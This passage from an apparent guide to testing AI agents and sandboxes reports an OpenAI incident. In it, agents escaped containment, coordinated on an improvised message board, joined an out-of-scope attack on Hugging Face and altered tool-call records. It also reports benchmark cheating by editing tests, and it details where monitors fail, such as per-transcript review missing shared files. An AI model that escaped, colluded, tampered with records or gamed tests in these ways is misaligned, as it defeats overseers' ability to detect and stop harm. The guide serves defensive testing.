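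OpenAI had the same weakness. It already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it acknowledges that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the July cyber evaluations. In August, it extended these monitors to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Responders must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

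On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network rules. The new monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop until about two and a half hours had passed, so the fast detection helped much less than it could have. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

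OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitor had rated as less serious than they were. In some, the review assumed that the agent had failed to get out because it hadn't obtained the information it wanted, but its requests had already reached outside services. As on 27 June, the mistake was to overlook the sandbox boundary. For a sandbox-level alert, reviewers can determine from the network log whether traffic got out, and it doesn't matter whether the agent found anything useful.

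By late October, OpenAI was using four layers of monitoring, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and other outlets describe:

- Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity and accept many false alarms. A random 5% of the activity they pass also goes to the next layer.
- A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
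- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can read the full transcript and run code in isolation.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

The comparison in the last layer suits combined risks because it uses both kinds of evidence. The 5% sample is mainly useful for estimating what the classifiers miss. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 10 harmful runs in 100,000, and a 5% sample of the unflagged runs would contain 0.5 of them on average.

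Internal coding work and the training of the most advanced models skip the first layer. The second layer reviews them after every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, which would help when a single turn takes a long time. It also tracks how often alerts occur during training. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, these trends inform decisions about whether to continue or modify a run. A rising alert rate can therefore justify action even when no single alert would.

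OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded July activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring to recognise the behaviour in that incident, and nobody has published an independent check. The September alert is better evidence of speed because it came from a new incident, but the under-rated cases show that the monitor was not yet reliable.

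In November, OpenAI described a "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project's off switch working. It should prevent a repeat of the mechanical failure in September, but the 35 seconds do not include any delay before someone gives the order.

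## Combined tests and a worked example

An agent that passes its behaviour tests can still cause harm in a sandbox that passes its boundary tests. The agent test runs in a secure sandbox with simulated services, so it measures how the agent behaves when there is no gap to find. A scripted sandbox test covers only the routes its author thought of. Neither test shows what a persistent agent does over many hours in a sandbox with a gap that the script missed.

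### Why separate results don't multiply

A single cause can raise all three terms of the risk formula (attempt, access and failure to stop the harm), so an operator who measures them separately can't assume they are independent and multiply them. For example, an agent with a longer time limit makes more attempts, learns more about its sandbox, and produces more activity for its monitors to read.

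Suppose each attempt to cross a boundary succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1%, the chance of at least one breach is 1% over ten attempts, about 10% over 100, and 63% over 1,000. In the same sandbox, an agent that stops at the first refused connection makes one attempt, while one that keeps looking for alternatives may make hundreds.

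The formula can be too pessimistic, because attempts on the same sandbox face the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sandbox has a gap, and each attempt finds an existing gap 10% of the time. The first attempt still has a 0.1% chance of success. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is only about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the sandbox has no gap.

The formula can greatly underestimate the risk when agents share what they find. Suppose a way out requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one of 100 isolated agents gets out is about 0.01%. If the 100 agents share what they find, they need each discovery only once. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is about 63%, so the chance that the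 group makes all three is about 25%, roughly 2,500 times the chance without sharing.

### What sharing did in the OpenAI incident

OpenAI meant the agents in its July cyber evaluation to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. Together they reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a very long run. An agent working alone would gain nothing from an experiment that could crash its own run, but some agents with little budget left volunteered for such experiments so that the others could learn from the result.

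The board also made agents more likely to attempt something harmful. Of the 533 agents active on it around the time the Hugging Face attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack. Many had noted in their reasoning that it was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Sharing occasionally had the opposite effect. One agent that was thinking of emailing a dataset's owner asked the board first, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

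The chance of stopping the agents may also have fallen. Some learned to make the record of a tool call differ from what had run, and passed the method on. METR found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and all the alterations appeared to be small tests. OpenAI said that its graders' and monitors' logs were unaffected. It may have meant different logs, but METR found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied for the investigation. An agent that breaks out of its container can therefore weaken the evidence that reviewers would use to catch it.

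METR's investigators had six days on site at OpenAI and could not query the model behind most of the attack. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the incident. Their remit did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's own report.

### OpenAI's figures on hard tasks, effort and the harness

*ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark OpenAI was running, draws its 898 tasks from real weaknesses in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. By OpenAI's figures, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

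METR says that agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, although an unsolved task may just be very hard. The benchmark's developers didn't intend to include impossible tasks, but it can be difficult to tell whether an attacker could ever exploit a particular weakness.

Impossible tasks also occur in office work. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave one to an agent in training. The agent was asked to complete a spreadsheet, but the task referred to linked files that it could not open. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break into the package service to get internet access, but failed. A deployed agent could easily face the same situation because of a dead link.

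Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, which is roughly how much text a model may generate while working through a problem. OpenAI had let some agents generate far more text than its public products allow, to measure the most the models could do.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) instead of the simpler prompts it uses for research. OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" feature on records from the incident. This feature has a second model check tool calls that need extra permissions, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

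OpenAI produced these figures itself and has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its research set-up. Its report doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs, and it names the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another. Without the starting rate, an operator cannot tell how much risk is left. At 5,000 tasks a week, a hundredfold fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave 25 incidents a week, while one from 1% to 0.01% would leave one every two weeks.

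Research from outside OpenAI also finds that prompts can have large effects, but the size varies a lot between models and tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made coding tasks impossible by changing a test so that it contradicted the written instructions. An agent could then pass only by cheating, for example by editing the test. On one set of short tasks, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% with a looser prompt to 1%, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest prompt. On tasks with many files, the stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

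The language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors were also uneven, catching 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short tasks but only 42% to 65% on the larger ones. An operator who measures a monitor on easy tasks will therefore overestimate how often it stops harm on difficult ones. The agents in this study are now old, so its absolute rates may not apply to current models.

An operator with its own harness cannot assume it will get OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, and an alarming result from a bare research harness may not apply to a finished product. Only testing the deployed configuration can show whether either result holds there.

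### Designing the combined test

A combined test runs the real agent and harness in a copy of the real sandbox. A second boundary around the copy protects everyone else if the agent breaks out of the sandbox.

| | Agent test | Sandbox test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What acts | The agent | A script, or a model told to escape | The agent, doing its normal job |
| Services | Simulated | Real software in a test copy | Real software in a test copy |
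| Tasks | Many, mostly short | None, or an instruction to escape | Ordinary, very hard and impossible |
| Main result | A rate of harmful actions | A list of limits that held or failed | Failures that need both the agent and the gap |

The two boundaries should not share software, credentials or administrators, because one mistake could then open both. One option is a separate cloud account with no route to the internet or the company's network. The harness still has to contact the model, so that connection needs its own filter. Tools that run on the model provider's servers would use the same connection, so the tester should turn them off or replace them with simulated versions. The tester should also record that the test did not cover the real tools.

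Shared services should run the same software version and settings as in deployment, with invented data and credentials that work only on the test copies. A simulated package service, like those in an agent test, would not contain the flaws that OpenAI's agents found. The tester can put a simulated internet between the two boundaries to answer and record requests. This shows what the agent does after it gets out, without exposing any real organisation to it.

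Zhong and colleagues' method is an easy way to make impossible coding tasks. Other impossible tasks can depend on a missing file or a nonexistent package. The agent should have the same number of retries as in deployment, because allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate in *ImpossibleBench* from 33% to 38%. Some runs should have a much larger budget than normal, in case the operator later raises the limit.

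The tester can also run the agent with and without an option to stop and hand the task to a person. In *ImpossibleBench*, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. If it reduces cheating in the agent under test, it is an easy safeguard to add to the product.

Agents' beliefs about the scoring can also change their behaviour. METR found that OpenAI's agents could already produce the answers to their tasks within hours of setting up the board. They withheld the answers because they expected a grader to check how they had obtained them, but OpenAI was not running such a check. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an effort to learn how the scorer worked rather than to find solutions. A combined test should therefore tell the agent only what it would know in deployment about how people will judge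 its work.

Agents that share a service in deployment should also share it in the test, but small groups may miss the problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July runs, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them. A conversation needs at least two such agents, but at that rate a group of 20 would contain only about one on average.

In some runs, the tester should deliberately add a gap to the inner sandbox, such as a credential with one permission more than the task needs. If the sandbox has no gap, the tester can't tell from a clean result whether the agent would have used one. These runs also test whether the monitors detect the agent using the gap. The tester should report them separately, because the real sandbox should not have that gap.

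For each run, the tester records whether the agent tried to exceed its declared access, whether it succeeded, and whether anyone or anything stopped it before it caused harm. The share of runs that end in harm estimates the overall probability directly, without assuming that the three terms are independent.

METR recommends that a person review tool calls live in high-risk runs. If the deployed agent will work without such a reviewer, adding one would change what the test measures. The person can instead watch the outer boundary and stop all runs if anything other than approved traffic to the model reaches it.

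The combined test should come after the separate ones. It is expensive, and a failure may not show which part to repair.

### An invented coding agent

Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix bugs reported in its issue tracker. The company and its numbers are made up. The agent will handle 5,000 tasks a week, or about 30 an hour. If a typical task takes 40 minutes, about 20 copies of it will be running at any time.

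The specification allows each agent to:

- edit a copy of the code in its sandbox;
- use a repository token to create, change and delete branches (separate lines of work on the code), except the main one;
- read every issue and post comments, which customers can see;
- download packages from an internal package service.

It allows no other network access. Under the scope, the agent also should delete only branches it created and should never put private code in a comment.

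The company lists four risks and sorts them with the two questions. It gets the answers about the boundary from a script that it runs before any agent test.

| Risk | Possible if the sandbox works as specified? | Boundary holds against a hostile program? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a colleague's branch with its token | Yes | Yes | Agent-level |
| An instruction hidden in an issue makes the agent post private code | Yes | Yes | Agent-level |
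| A program in the sandbox reaches an internal database that the specification doesn't list | No | No | Sandbox-level |
| An agent uses the package service to reach the internet or pass files to other agents | No | No | Combined |

The database case is sandbox-level because code in an installed package could connect to the database even if the agent never looks for gaps.

### Closing the gaps first

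The script connects to the database on its first try because a network rule from an old project is still active. This result alone blocks the release, however well the agent behaves. The company removes the rule and reruns every check in the script.

The script finds that the agents' credential for the package service can upload files as well as download them, and that the service will fetch a page from a server the tester set up outside the company. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes the same weakness in machines that automatically build and test software, which also restrict code to a list of permitted destinations.

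The company replaces the credential with a read-only one and follows GitLab's four recommendations:

1. It blocks the parts of the service that someone downloading packages never needs, such as the administration pages and the function that renews access tokens.
2. It lets the service contact only the package registries it serves.
3. It sets alerts for unusual use, such as long connections, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any call to an administration page.
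4. It secures the service as if it faced the public internet, because untrusted code can reach it.

GitLab's advice is sensible, but following it cannot rule out an unknown flaw in the service. An agent that took control of the service could still reach the public registries. The company treats this risk as unresolved until the combined test.

### Measuring the agent-level risks

With the known gaps closed, the company runs the agent 600 times on tasks where it might delete the wrong branch, and sees no wrongful deletions. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate of wrongful deletions. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. At 5,000 tasks a week, the agent could still make up to 25 wrongful deletions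 a week.

The true number may be zero, but 600 clean runs do not show that deletions will be rare enough to ignore. The company would need 15,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one a week by testing alone.

If human reviewers must approve deletions and they stop 90% of the wrongful ones, the limit falls from 25 a week to 2.5. The company tests this rate by planting 50 wrongful requests among ordinary ones, and its reviewers catch 45. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as low as 78%, which would put the limit at about 5.5 a week.

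Multiplying by the reviewers' failure rate also assumes that the agent's mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones, but they may be harder. For example, if the agent confuses two branches because their names are nearly identical, a reviewer could confuse them too. The planted requests should therefore include mistakes the agent has made, or the closest equivalents the company can construct.

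A narrower token works better here. The company changes the specification and the repository's settings so that the token works only on branches the agent created. Deleting a colleague's branch is now outside the declared access, and a script can check whether the server refuses it. The company no longer has to estimate a small rate from a limited number of runs. The agent can still delete its own work, which the company accepts.

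The risk from the hidden instruction is calculated differently because the number of attempts depends on the attacker. The company plants instructions in 200 test issues, and the agent posts private code in four of them, or 2%. If an attacker files 50 such issues and each has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The company decides that the agent will only draft replies to customers' issues, and a developer will read each draft before posting it. A hidden instruction could still make the agent write harmful code on one of its own branches. A developer must already review code before it enters the main branch, so the company adds examples of such harmful code to the tests it gives reviewers.

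### Running the combined test

The company runs ten groups of agents in a separate cloud account. Each group has 20 agents, the number that will work at once, and they share fresh copies of the package service and issue tracker. One task in five is impossible, either because two tests contradict each other or because the task needs a package that doesn't exist. The agents have four times their normal budget.

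Five groups use the repaired sandbox. Some agents request the missing package repeatedly, but none gets past the inner boundary. In the other five groups, the company deliberately restores the credential's permission to upload files. Agents in two of these groups discover that they can upload files and start leaving them for one another.

The transcript monitor catches this in only one of the two groups. In the other, it reads each agent's transcript separately, and saving a file looks harmless in each one. The alerts on the package service don't help either, because they are triggered by large transfers and these files are small. The company adds an alert for any upload by an agent, then repeats the runs with the added gap. Earlier tests could not have revealed this weakness, because the agent tests used one agent at a time and the script did not involve the monitor.

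The five clean groups are useful evidence, but they don't show that a breach is unlikely. The exact 95% upper bound on the breach rate is 45% per group, and the sample is too small for the 3/n rule. The company could run more groups, but even 100 clean ones would only lower the bound to 3%. The company therefore uses the combined test to find failures that the other tests missed, and relies on repairs and monitoring to control the remaining risk.

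### The decision record

Before release, the company records what it tested, how many runs it made, the results and which risks it accepted. It also records the versions and settings of the model, harness, prompt, tools, credentials, network rules and safeguards, along with the time limit and the number of agents that may run at once.

| Risk | Test result | Change | What remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
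| Deleting a colleague's branch | None in 600 runs, or up to 25 a week | Token limited to the agent's own branches, and checked with a script | Loss of the agent's own work | Release |
| Posting private code | 4 in 200 planted issues | A developer posts each reply | Drafts that the developer misreads | Release, and test reviewers every month |
| Open internal database | The script connected | Rule removed and every check repeated | Addresses the script didn't try | Block release until the repair passes |
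| Package service with wider reach | Uploads and outside connections worked | Read-only credential, restricted connections and new alerts | Unknown flaws in the service | Release with no more than 20 agents at once |

The person responsible for the agent and the person responsible for the sandbox both sign the record. They also name the results that would make them withdraw the agent, such as any connection to an address outside the specification. Agreeing on this beforehand makes it harder to explain away an alert once people depend on the agent.

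### When to sort the risks again

The decision applies only to the configuration in the record. The table lists the changes that require a new triage, which begins with the two sorting questions.

| Change | What it can affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | How often the agent attempts harm, and which gaps it can find | Agent tests, escape tests that use the model, and the combined test |
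| New tool | The ways a tool call can lead to harm | Tests for each new risk, including where the tool runs |
| New credential | What the agent can do with it beyond the task | A script that tries each right the specification excludes |
| New network rule | Which systems the agent can reach | Every scripted check, and the combined test if the rule admits a new service |
| Longer tasks or larger budgets | How many attempts the agent makes, and whether it finds other agents | Agent tests and the combined test at the new length |

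Changing only the model can introduce a combined risk that the previous model did not pose in the same sandbox, because the new model can have learned different habits in training. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had, in rare cases during training, learned to communicate through improvised channels even when its official collaboration tool was off. The more serious cases became much more common as one training run went on.

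A new harness or system prompt should also trigger a fresh triage, because both appeared to matter a lot in OpenAI's experiments. A large increase in the number of agents sharing a service should trigger one too, even if each agent's task stays the same.

OpenAI recommends using AI agents to keep testing whether the most important limits still hold, in order to catch changes that nobody thought were relevant to security. A smaller company can run its script every night and set a date for the next full triage, even if nobody has reported a change.
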